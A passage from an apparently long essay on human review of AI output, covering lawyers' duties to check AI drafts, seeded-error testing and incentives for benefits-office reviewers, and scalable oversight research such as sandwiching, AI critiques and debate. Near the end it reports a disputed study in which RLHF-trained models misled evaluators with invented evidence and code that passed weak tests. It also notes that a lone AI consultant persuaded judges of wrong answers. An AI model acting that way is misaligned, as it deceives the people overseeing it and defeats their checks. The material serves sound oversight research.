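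Under *duty by checkability*, reviewers owe the most checking where checking is easy and reliable. California's second draft and its statute both tend toward this approach, with a strict duty for citations and a looser one for everything else. The approach is fairer, because people shouldn't be disciplined for failing to do what they couldn't have done. It is also easier for a regulator to enforce. Anyone with a legal database can show that a cited case doesn't exist, but it is much harder to show that a lawyer used too little judgment about strategy.

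The objection to basing a lawyer's duty of review on how easily the output can be checked is that the duty is then lightest where the client may depend on the lawyer most. The rule could also reward firms for using bad tools, since they could reduce their duties by choosing a program that gives no sources. A sensible version would therefore also consider how easy to check the firm could reasonably have made the output.

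The last position is that nobody should sign off on output that is impossible to check. If a reviewer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, a signature misleads whoever relies on it. Forbidding sign-off forces the organization to find another safeguard or leave the work to people.

*Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a draft opinion that would say AI agents should never take depositions (sworn interviews with witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A committee was due to vote on it in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote likely in the spring. California's statute similarly forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

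A lawyer could check the work in Florida's examples, but the review would come too late. The transcript of a deposition conducted by an agent would show the bad questions, but by then the witness has answered them. In a negotiation, the other side may have accepted the agent's offer before the lawyer sees it. Requiring approval before each offer would solve the problem for negotiations, but hardly for live questioning.

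A ban on sign-off where review is "impossible" makes more sense if it applies only where the reviewer would approve wrong outputs about as often as right ones. If it covered every output that might contain an undetectable error, it would cover most human work too. Partners, for example, have always signed briefs by junior lawyers without being able to prove that no argument was missing.

### A citation and a missing argument

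An invented example shows where these positions differ. Suppose an AI drafts a short motion that cites a single case. A lawyer whose time costs $240 an hour can confirm the citation in two minutes. Looking for a good argument that the draft left out takes an hour and succeeds only half the time. Either a wrong citation or a missing argument would cost $5,000.

| | Wrong citation | Missing argument |
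|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 2% | 5% |
| Expected loss without a check | $100 | $250 |
| Cost of the check | $8 | $240 |
| Share of errors the check catches | 99% | 50% |
| Expected loss the check prevents | $99 | $125 |

If lawyers had to make only the checks that cost less than the losses they prevent, this lawyer would confirm the citation, which costs $8 and prevents a $99 loss. The lawyer would skip the search for missing arguments, which costs $240 and prevents a loss of only $125, even though a missing argument is the larger risk, at $250 compared with $100 for the citation. The lawyer would then have removed $99 of a total risk of $350, or 28 percent, but the signature on the motion would look the same as if they had removed nearly all of it.

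A uniform duty would require both checks, which together would cost $248 and prevent $224 in losses. A duty based on stakes would require the lawyer to check for the missing argument first. One based on checkability would probably lead to the same choice as the cost rule. A ban on sign-off would not apply, because a lawyer who finds half of the missing arguments is doing some good.

If $5,000 is the whole loss, skipping the search is the right decision, because the search costs $240 and would save only $125 on average. But nobody should then treat the signature as evidence about something the lawyer didn't check. The search becomes worthwhile once a missing argument would cost more than $9,600.

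The cost rule gives worse results when lawyers count only their own losses, because a missing argument mostly harms the client, who may never find out. Opposing lawyers have no reason to point out a good argument that the draft left out, though they have every reason to expose a fake citation. Under California's statute, they must usually give the lawyer 21 days to correct it before asking the court for a penalty. The lawyer's own review may therefore be the client's only protection against a missing argument, even though the lawyer has less reason to look for one than for a fake citation.

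The comparison depends on the numbers. A brief with 25 citations has 25 chances of an error, so the citations could easily be the larger risk. They would still take little effort to check, and the difficulty would remain for whatever the lawyer left unchecked.

### What to do about the unchecked part

The lawyer in the example has several alternatives to signing without searching for missing arguments. One is to make the output easier to check. The AI could list every argument it considered and explain why it rejected the ones it left out. If this cut the search from an hour to 20 minutes, the cost would fall to $80, and the search would be worth making. But a list can also narrow the lawyer's attention to what is on it. If the lawyer then found only 30 percent of missing arguments instead of half, the search would prevent $75 in losses, less than the $80 it cost.

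A more expert reviewer could also check the output. A specialist who charges $400 an hour, needs half an hour and finds 90 percent of missing arguments would cost $200 and prevent $225 in losses. That advantage disappears if the specialist needs another hour to learn the facts of the case. California's existing competence rule already allows a lawyer who lacks the skill for a matter to consult a competent colleague, acquire the skill in time or refer the client elsewhere.

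The lawyer could also tell the client what the review left out, for example by saying, "I confirmed the case we cite, but I did not look for arguments that the draft omits." This helps because the client may know the stakes better than the lawyer does. If a missing argument would cost the client $50,000, the client should pay for the search, because it would prevent an expected loss of $1,250.

The disclosures in the actual rules are less useful. California's statute requires lawyers to tell the court that they used generative AI, but the judge can't tell from that what anyone checked. The March draft would have required lawyers to inform the client when using AI posed a significant risk. The June draft removed that threshold and requires lawyers only to evaluate what they should communicate. Morris wants the threshold back, because otherwise lawyers may disclose every trivial use or nothing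 at all. Even a specific disclosure can turn into a standard paragraph in every letter, and a client with no legal training may not know what to do with it.

Finally, the lawyer could write the motion without AI. This is safer only if the lawyer misses fewer arguments than the AI. Suppose the lawyer would miss an argument 3 percent of the time, for an expected loss of $150. Using the AI then adds $100 to the expected loss, which is worth about 25 minutes of the lawyer's time. If the AI saves two hours, using it is the better choice overall. Whether it is better for the client depends on who keeps the savings, since the client bears the extra risk.

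### When checking takes the time that AI saved

The law lecturer Joshua Yuvaraj argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that whatever efficiency lawyers gain from AI comes with a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so the net value to them is often negligible. His first premise is that generative AI has no reliable connection to reality and doesn't show how it reaches its answers. His second is that lawyers have overriding duties of honesty, including a duty not to mislead the court, so they can't accept a few false statements in exchange for speed.

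How far this is true depends on how much effort it takes to check the output compared with doing the work without AI. Suppose an AI summarizes a 2,000-page file. To be sure that the summary omits nothing important, the lawyer would have to read the file, and would then hardly need the summary. Yuvaraj's argument is strong here. It is much weaker when an AI searches thousands of rulings for one that supports a particular point. The lawyer has to read only the ruling it finds, and would have had to read that ruling before citing it anyway.

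The claim that the need for verification grows with efficiency is partly right. A lawyer who uses AI to produce ten briefs in the time one used to take has ten briefs to check. But each brief should need less checking as the tools improve. If only one citation in 1,000 were wrong, the $8 check in the example would prevent $4.95 in losses on average, and a rule based only on cost would drop it.

California's statute would still require the check. One argument for this is that false citations also waste the time of the court and opposing counsel, as the judges in Floyd's case noted, and a lawyer may leave those losses out of the calculation. If they came to another $5,000, the check would prevent $9.90 in losses and would again be worth making. At a much lower error rate, even this argument would fail, and the duty to check would have to rest on the principle that lawyers should know what they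 are telling a court.

Who pays for the checking also matters. Captain Compliance reports that the New York guidelines allow lawyers to bill clients for checking AI output. Lawyers may not bill for time AI saved them or time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. A lawyer who charges by the hour can therefore check thoroughly at the client's expense, but can't bill for learning where the tool tends to fail, which would help them decide what to check. A lawyer who charges a fixed fee loses income with every hour of checking.

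## Setting up the review and testing that it catches errors

Whether reviewers check carefully depends on more than how a firm bills for checking. The organization also decides what reviewers see first, how long their queue is, how often they meet an error, and what happens to them when they reject an output. It can then measure how often they catch errors, although none of the laws on human involvement described earlier requires it to know this.

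Suppose a benefits office uses AI to draft decisions on claims, and a case officer must approve each draft before it goes out. About 5 percent of the drafts are wrong, and a proper check takes 12 minutes.

### Recording the officer's judgment first

The officer could read the claim and record a provisional decision, with the main reason for it, before the screen shows the AI's draft. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested several *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. An office that let its staff choose the design they liked best could therefore end up with a less effective one.

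Later results are mixed. The physicians who tested the medical search system CORA answered on their own first, but still tended to give up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The 2026 trial in which doctors consulted AI before or after forming their own opinion found a benefit either way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) treats the effect of order as a hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

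A better reason to record the officer's judgment first may be that the office otherwise can't distinguish an officer who agreed with a draft from one who deferred to it. The record also lets the office count how often officers switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse. EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision for this reason, in tasks that are not urgent.

The method suits decisions with a short answer. Writing a 30-page report to compare with the AI's is impractical, but before opening the draft, a reviewer can list what a complete report has to cover.

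*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to write a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI. If only disagreement takes extra work, approval becomes the easy choice, as it did in the experiment with greenhouse gas figures. Reviewers can start pasting in a stock sentence, though, so someone has to read a sample of the reasons.

A second officer could also judge the claim without seeing the first one's decision. If each officer catches 60 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84 percent. But some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose every officer catches the obvious half and only 20 percent of the rest. One officer still catches 60 percent overall, but two catch just 68 percent. Ghanem cites a classic experiment in which programs that different people wrote independently failed on the same inputs far more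 often than chance would explain. A colleague with different knowledge may therefore help more than another officer with the same training.

### Limiting the queue

A seven-hour day holds 35 checks of 12 minutes. If the office sends the officer 120 drafts, each gets three and a half minutes.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model for estimating the effect. It treats checking as a search, in which the chance of having found an error after *V* minutes is

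1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If 12 minutes is enough to catch 60 percent of errors, *κ* is about 13 minutes, and a check of three and a half minutes catches about 23 percent.

| In one day | 35 checks of 12 minutes | 120 checks of 3.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts in the queue | 1.75 | 6 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| Wrong drafts approved | 0.7 | 4.6 |

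The officer with the long queue approves more than six times as many wrong decisions, but also catches slightly more. If all 120 letters will go out anyway, a quick look at every draft therefore catches more errors in this model than a proper check of 35. This assumes that the officer can start finding errors immediately. If it takes three minutes to open the file and read the claim, the quick look leaves half a minute for finding errors. It then catches only about 5 percent of them, or 0.3 a day, and the proper checks both catch more errors and approve fewer wrong decisions. Most case files probably work more like this.

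An office with 120 drafts a day and one officer can hire more people, let claims wait, or send some decisions out without a sign-off and check a sample later. Ghanem prefers the last option when there is too little time for a competent review, provided that the organization can reverse the action and has set limits on it in advance. EDPS points out that sampling finds errors after the decision has taken effect and doesn't protect people outside the sample. It therefore suits an overpayment that the office can correct next month much better than a refusal that could make someone lose their home.

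Better AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it also tends to increase the number of outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while applications triple. If it used to approve 20 harmful applications out of 1,000, it now approves 30 out of 3,000.

A short queue gives officers time to check but doesn't make them use it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against their own gain from a correct result. This worker may skip checks because the organization bears most of the loss, even without any bias or mistaken trust. In the model, small differences in how well people can detect errors lead to abrupt differences in behavior. A slightly weaker checker may stop checking altogether, and a more capable AI can make this more likely.

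Data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays illustrate the model. The clinician got every finding right in 17 cases alone and in 15 with AI, and took 173 seconds per case alone and 117 with AI. The clinician detected only an estimated 9 percent or so of the AI's errors. The two-case difference could easily be chance, but the example shows how a measured time saving can hide a loss of checking.

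### Planting errors for reviewers to find

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object. They missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a benefits decision is different from searching an image, but an officer who hasn't seen a mistake for weeks has a similar reason to stop looking. As *Flow-by-Flow* points out, checking can therefore become more expensive as the output gets more accurate.

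Airport security tests its screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which occasionally adds a fictional weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener has to respond as if the weapon were real and immediately learns whether they caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends the technique as a model for overseeing automated decisions.

An office can do the same with *seeded errors*, known mistakes that it places among real outputs:

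1. Collect drafts with known errors, preferably mistakes the AI has really made.
2. Add drafts that experts have confirmed to be right, to measure false rejections.
3. Mix both into the queue at random. Officers should know that tests happen but not which drafts are tests.
4. Make sure the software stops every seeded draft, so that no claimant receives one if the officer approves it.
5. Tell the officer the result straight away.

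If 5 percent of the drafts in the queue contain seeded errors, an officer who checks 35 drafts a day will see one or two of them. Checking them takes about 20 minutes. If the AI itself is wrong about 5 percent of the time, the seeding roughly doubles the number of errors the officer sees. If the AI is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, the same seeding makes errors about ten times as common.

The results mean little if officers can recognize the tests. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) compares two ways of making the tests. It is easy to alter correct outputs in large numbers, but the errors may not look like the AI's own. Reusing the AI's past mistakes avoids this problem but requires a stock of mistakes that somebody caught, which leaves out the kinds of error that everyone has missed.

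Ghanem proposes checking whether seeded errors are too easy by dividing reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors from other sources. If reviewers miss 60 percent of the AI's errors and 40 percent of the others, the ratio is 1.5, and a test that used only the others would make the reviewers look better than they are. Someone has to find the AI's own errors first through a slower, more thorough check, but a modest sample of drafts might be enough for a rough answer.

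### Rewarding, punishing and protecting reviewers

Making people accountable can reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But it matters what people are accountable for. The staff of Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, were accountable for the number of debt notices.

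Paying reviewers for accuracy is expensive when the AI is good. Suppose a check takes effort worth $3 to the officer and catches 60 percent of errors. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, checking changes the outcome in only 3 percent of cases. A bonus for every correct decision would have to be at least $100 to make the effort worthwhile, and the office would pay it on 98 drafts out of 100. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.5 percent, the bonus would have to be at least $1,000. Yin and colleagues prove that for every reward based only on the accuracy of the final output, the payment needed grows without limit as errors become rarer.

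They solve it by paying for seeded errors instead. If 5 percent of drafts are seeded and the officer earns $100 for each one caught, checking a draft is again worth $3 to the officer on average. The office pays only about $3 per draft, however good the AI is. The model assumes that officers respond rationally to money and can't identify the tests. A public office may also not want to pay such bonuses. The argument also applies to praise or promotion, since an officer who is rewarded for a clean record can get one by trusting a good AI.

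Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding the checking itself where the organization can observe it. This is cheaper than waiting for rare errors, but officers may learn to appear to check, for example by opening every attachment without reading anything.

Penalties are harder to get right. A reviewer who gets into trouble only for approving wrong drafts can stay safe by rejecting every doubtful one, which delays valid claims for no reason. Raising the fine for skipped checks may not help either. In a game theory model, officers skip just as many checks after the fine rises, because auditors respond by auditing less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties" in connection with AI models that audit each other, but it applies to people as well. Suppose skipping a check saves an officer $5 of effort. If the fine is $50, the officer will check as long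 as the chance of an audit is above 10 percent. If the fine rises to $100, a 5 percent chance is enough, so an auditor who wants to save money audits half as often.

In laboratory experiments, people do inspect less when punishments are higher, but offenders respond to penalties more than the model predicts. A larger fine may therefore reduce offenses somewhat. An organization can avoid most of the paradox by fixing the number of audits in advance and keeping to it.

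In Bauer's model, penalties fall on companies instead of reviewers. A provider promises clients that competent people can step in when its AI fails, and agrees to pay if they don't. Suppose a failure would cost a client $100,000, and the client could prove it only half the time. The provider would have to promise to pay at least $200,000 to cover the loss on average. If courts cut every such penalty down to the actual loss, the penalties would be too small to show which providers have capable reviewers. The argument is about how much courts should enforce, and it doesn't show that fining individual reviewers would improve their work.

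Reviewers also need protection from being penalized when they disagree with the AI, as Ahn (2026) argues in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*. A rule against retaliation may not be enough, because employees often know what their employer would prefer. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI designed to be fair and others with recommendations from one that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first, even when nobody had stated those interests.

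The benefits office could start by removing any target for the number of approvals. It should also avoid a target for overrides, which officers could meet by rejecting drafts at random. When an officer wrongly rejects a draft after an honest check, the office should explain the mistake and count it in the false-rejection rate, but not hold it against the officer. Otherwise, officers will learn that agreeing with the AI is safest.

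### When approval makes an output more likely to be right

Suppose that 1,000 drafts pass through the office, 50 of them wrong. An officer who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 3 percent of right drafts approves 20 wrong drafts and 921.5 right ones, on average. Of the approved drafts, 2.1 percent are wrong, compared with 5 percent before the review. In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, the share of approved outputs that are wrong is

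*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

When *c* equals *f*, this equals *e*, and the signature carries no information. The table compares the officer with two colleagues who reject drafts at random.

| | Catches 60%, wrongly rejects 3% | Rejects 3% at random | Rejects 5.85% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts approved, out of 50 | 20 | 48.5 | 47.1 |
| Right drafts approved, out of 950 | 921.5 | 921.5 | 894.4 |
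| Override rate | 5.85% | 3% | 5.85% |
| Approved drafts that are wrong | 2.1% | 5% | 5% |

The careful officer and the colleague in the last column have the same override rate, so a manager who tracked only that rate could not tell them apart.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk to victims of domestic violence. EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The 5 percent they changed could include most of the system's mistakes or hardly any of them. To find out, an auditor would need to know how often the system was wrong and whether the officers' changes improved its assessments.

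An override rate of zero can be more revealing. Suppose 5 percent of drafts are wrong and an officer approves 200 in a row. If the officer caught 60 percent of errors and never rejected a correct draft, each draft would have a 3 percent chance of rejection, and 200 straight approvals would happen only about 0.2 percent of the time (0.97²⁰⁰). If the officer also rejected 3 percent of correct drafts by mistake, the figure would fall to about 0.0006 percent. The officer is therefore almost certainly catching fewer than 60 percent of errors.

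But this conclusion depends on knowing how often the AI is wrong. If its error rate were 0.5 percent, an officer with the same catch rate and no false rejections would have a 55 percent chance of approving 200 drafts in a row. A long run of approvals is therefore strong evidence of rubber-stamping only if the AI makes errors fairly often.

### How large the test must be

Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly, but a short test is imprecise. If an officer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the measured rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 78 percent. If the officer catches 120 of 200, the interval runs from 53 to 67 percent. Twenty errors are enough to identify someone who catches almost nothing, but not to compare two reasonably good officers.

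If an officer reviews 35 drafts a day and 5 percent contain a seeded error, the officer needs about 114 working days to see 200 seeded errors. The AI may well have changed by then. Ten officers together would reach 200 in less than 12 working days, but the result would be a team average, which can hide a weak reviewer. For example, the average is 60 percent if nine officers catch 66 percent of the errors and one catches 6 percent.

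Measuring the catch rate on natural errors takes much more work. If 5 percent of drafts contain an error, experts would have to check about 4,000 drafts thoroughly to find 200 errors. They would have to check approved drafts as well as rejected ones, because all the errors that officers missed are in the approved drafts.

The office can still learn something by rechecking a random sample of approved drafts. If experts recheck 100 and find nothing wrong, the share of approved drafts that are wrong could still be as high as 3 percent. Lijo uses the same reasoning to work out when people can stop checking. In one example, finding an error that is there takes 5 minutes on average and repairing it takes 10, while an error that nobody catches wastes 600 minutes. Checking then saves time if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is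 below that, the organization must thoroughly check 352 drafts in a row and find them all correct.

Reviewers who are told too low an error rate can check too little and miss errors. Lijo had an AI model check drafts of short financial briefs against company filings and told it how often the drafter made errors. When the stated rate was a tenth of the true one, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. With the true rate, it let none through. People may react differently, but an office that tells its officers "the system is 99 percent accurate" should at least make sure this is true for the cases they review.

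### What an auditor should ask for

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls oversight "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer can't really exercise independent judgment. It recommends explicit tests of what the reviewer can do, in place of the claim that a human is involved. *Human review*, part of the advice on auditing AI from the ICO, Britain's privacy regulator, asks organizations to document how they test, including the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and the errors they will tolerate.

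| Ask for | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Results of seeded tests, for each reviewer and type of error | Catch rate, false-rejection rate and the number of tests behind them |
| A random sample of approved outputs | Errors that an independent expert finds |
| Every rejection, with the reason | Whether the reviewer was right, and what happened afterwards |
| Judgments recorded before the AI's answer | How often reviewers changed their minds, and in which direction |
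| Time spent on each review and the length of the queue | Typical times far below what a proper check takes |
| The screen and files the reviewer had | Facts that reviewers needed but could not see |
| Performance targets and reporting lines | Rewards for speed or agreement, and pressure on people who override |
| The date of the last test and the tool's version | Results that describe an older system |
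| A demonstration of stopping the system | How long it takes, and whether the reviewer can do it alone |

The first two rows matter most because only they can show how many errors get past the reviewer. The others help explain a bad result, as does much of the evidence that Colorado's rules mention, such as the reviewer's time and authority. Ahn similarly warns that a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good, and would combine the figures with a close reading of individual cases.

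Some common statistics are weak evidence that review catches errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that reading an AI's changes to a program, running the tests and comparing the result with the task takes far more effort than clicking "approve". The number of approved changes therefore doesn't show how closely reviewers looked or whether they ever changed the result.

An auditor can also run a live test. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organization deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. At the benefits office, the auditor could submit a claim whose documents contradict the AI's summary and see whether the officer notices.

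The office should decide before the test what result would be unacceptable, since it will be tempted to excuse a bad one afterwards. Suppose its officers catch 12 of 200 seeded errors, or 6 percent, and also reject 6 percent of the correct drafts. Their approval adds nothing, because they are no more likely to reject a wrong draft than a correct one, and asking them to be more careful is unlikely to change that. The ICO advises having a fallback ready, such as a return to manual processing while developers fix the system. The officers would then decide the claims themselves, at perhaps a third of the speed, until they passed a new test.

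## Reviewing output that no one can check unaided

If its reviewers fail a test, a benefits office can go back to deciding claims by hand, as it did before it used AI. An organization can't do this when an AI does work that none of its staff could do, or more work than they have time to check.

Reviewers who lack the skill to check AI output often lack the time too. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes programmers whom OpenAI paid to review short pieces of AI-written code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece. At that pace, a reviewer can check eight pieces in a seven-hour day, while an AI agent can write thousands of lines overnight. The programmers still missed errors, partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries the code used.

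*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term *oversight gap* for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Expertise, staff and monitoring tools increase an organization's capacity to close the gap, but the organization may decide that using this capacity costs too much.

*Scalable oversight* is research on methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Most of it deals with reviewers' lack of skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no research on extending human oversight to very large volumes of output, and no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. Researchers designed many of these methods for use in training AI models on human judgments, but a person who has to sign off on an output faces much the same problem.

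### Testing non-experts against experts

A method for judging work that nobody can judge unaided is hard to test, because nobody knows when the method has failed. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task that an AI does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Ordinary people then try to get the right answers with the AI's help, and experts score those answers only at the end. The ordinary people stand in for everyone in a future where AI outperforms experts too.

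In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions in specialized subjects. Others answered questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. The study used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

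| Share of answers that were right | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants asked the chatbot about each possible answer separately, restarted the conversation to see whether it would answer the same way, and asked for quotations they could find in the story. They learned to trust its factual claims more than its arithmetic.

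These results come from only four people per task. Each task started with five, but Bowman and colleagues left out one person who did better alone than the AI and so didn't count as a non-expert for the test. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, so participants could see which strategies worked. Someone reviewing work beyond any expert's ability wouldn't get that feedback.

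The participants also became too confident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached 99 percent confidence, the highest possible, the answer was right only 81 percent of the time.

People and AI working together also rarely outperform whichever of the two is better alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies, which found that the combination did worse on average.

### Breaking the work into parts

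One way to check a difficult output is to divide it into pieces that a person can judge. Perhaps nobody can check a 300-page safety analysis of a chemical plant as a whole, but an engineer can check whether a particular valve opens at the stated pressure. A training method called *iterated amplification* combines the answers to many easier questions to judge the answer to a hard one.

The person still has to judge every part, and small risks add up. Suppose the analysis has 100 parts, each with a 1 percent chance of an error, and the engineer catches 90 percent of errors. The chance that at least one error remains is about 9.5 percent, compared with 63 percent without any review. That may still be too high for a chemical plant.

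Someone also has to judge whether the parts fit together. If a plant's cooling system and fire sprinklers rely on the same backup pump, the description of each can be correct even though the plant can't run both in an emergency. An engineer who checks the parts one at a time will miss this error.

When no single expert knows enough, several can each contribute what they know. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses judgments that rule out an answer without identifying the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is.

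An auditor can use these partial judgments to estimate how often an AI is wrong. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, each with equal probability. When the AI is wrong, the expert has a one in three chance of having ruled out its answer. If experts rule out the AI's answer on 5 percent of all questions, the AI is wrong on about 15 percent. This helps the person signing off on a particular answer much less, because the experts have identified only a third of the AI's wrong answers.

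### AI-written critiques

A second AI, or the same one in a separate step, can list the flaws it finds in an output. The reviewer then has to judge whether each flaw is real, which is usually easier than finding it. The reviewer also has to decide how much weight to give an empty list.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of AI models trained to criticize summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though flaws in their own summaries were harder to point out. But the models could apparently often detect a bad answer without stating the reason in a critique, and larger models were not clearly better in this respect. A critique that lists no flaws is therefore weak evidence that an output is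 sound.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find errors in code. Programmers planted subtle bugs and made sure that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT still caught more of the planted bugs than the paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, and the settings that made it find more real bugs also made it report more false ones.

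Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's list found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments and more rarely added their own. Because they mainly removed false alarms, their sign-off added little if its purpose was to stop faulty code.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, second raters disagreed that strongly 6 percent of the time. Part of the difference may arise because the 24 percent figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and because a mistaken critique can still persuade people.

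These experiments used models several generations old, and today's critic models presumably find more flaws. But McAleese and colleagues tested short pieces of code and did not study bugs that spread across many lines, while current agents routinely change many files at once.

### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and try to expose the errors in each other's arguments. Each AI has a strong incentive to point out the crucial flaw in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find it but must still recognize which side failed to answer a good objection. The method works only if a true answer is generally easier to defend than a false one.

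In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether debate between AIs helped judges answer questions about science fiction stories the judges could not read. The debaters could read the stories, and software checked whether their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent after a debate. In a third condition, *consultancy*, a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it. The researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time, and judges were right in 78 percent of cases.

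Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were, using AI models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. A reviewer who questions a chatbot at length may feel that they have tested its answer, but no opposing AI is there to point out the evidence it left out.

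In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine kinds of task, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, as with mathematics problems, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. Much of the gain in the experiment with stories may therefore have come from judges learning what the hidden text said, rather than from following an argument beyond their ability.

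Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a real AI system would. It convinced the judges equally often whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one, so their agreement gave no information about whether the answer was right. In debate, the judges were a little less likely to accept a right answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

### Training AI on the reviewers' approval

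Reviewers may also face output that training has shaped to win approval from people like them. Many developers train language models on human ratings, which makes the kinds of answers people approve more common. If the raters overlook certain errors, the training can reward answers that contain them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of a model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. After the training, evaluators were worse at spotting the model's wrong answers, while the share of right answers hardly rose.

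| Evaluators' catch rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions, with training on ratings of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Text questions, with training on general chatbot ratings | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

After the training, faulty programs more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. Wrong answers about the texts came with more convincing evidence, some of it invented.

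These results are now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports major bugs in the training setup that may explain much of the effect. A corrected rerun of one of the experiments found no evidence for the original claim. The size of the effect under ordinary training is therefore unknown. The incentive remains, though, so an organization that trains its AI on its reviewers' approvals should expect their catch rate to change. It would need to repeat its tests with errors from the newly trained model.

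### Showing people evidence without a verdict

A more recent trial with human reviewers suggests that the kind of AI help matters a lot. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They also built an AI checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave a verdict and a confidence level. The checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for the average participant.

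The checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low, so the researchers gave people the 280 sentences it was least sure of and accepted its verdict on the rest. On those 280, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the checker. Splitting the work this way raised accuracy over all the sentences to 89.3 percent.

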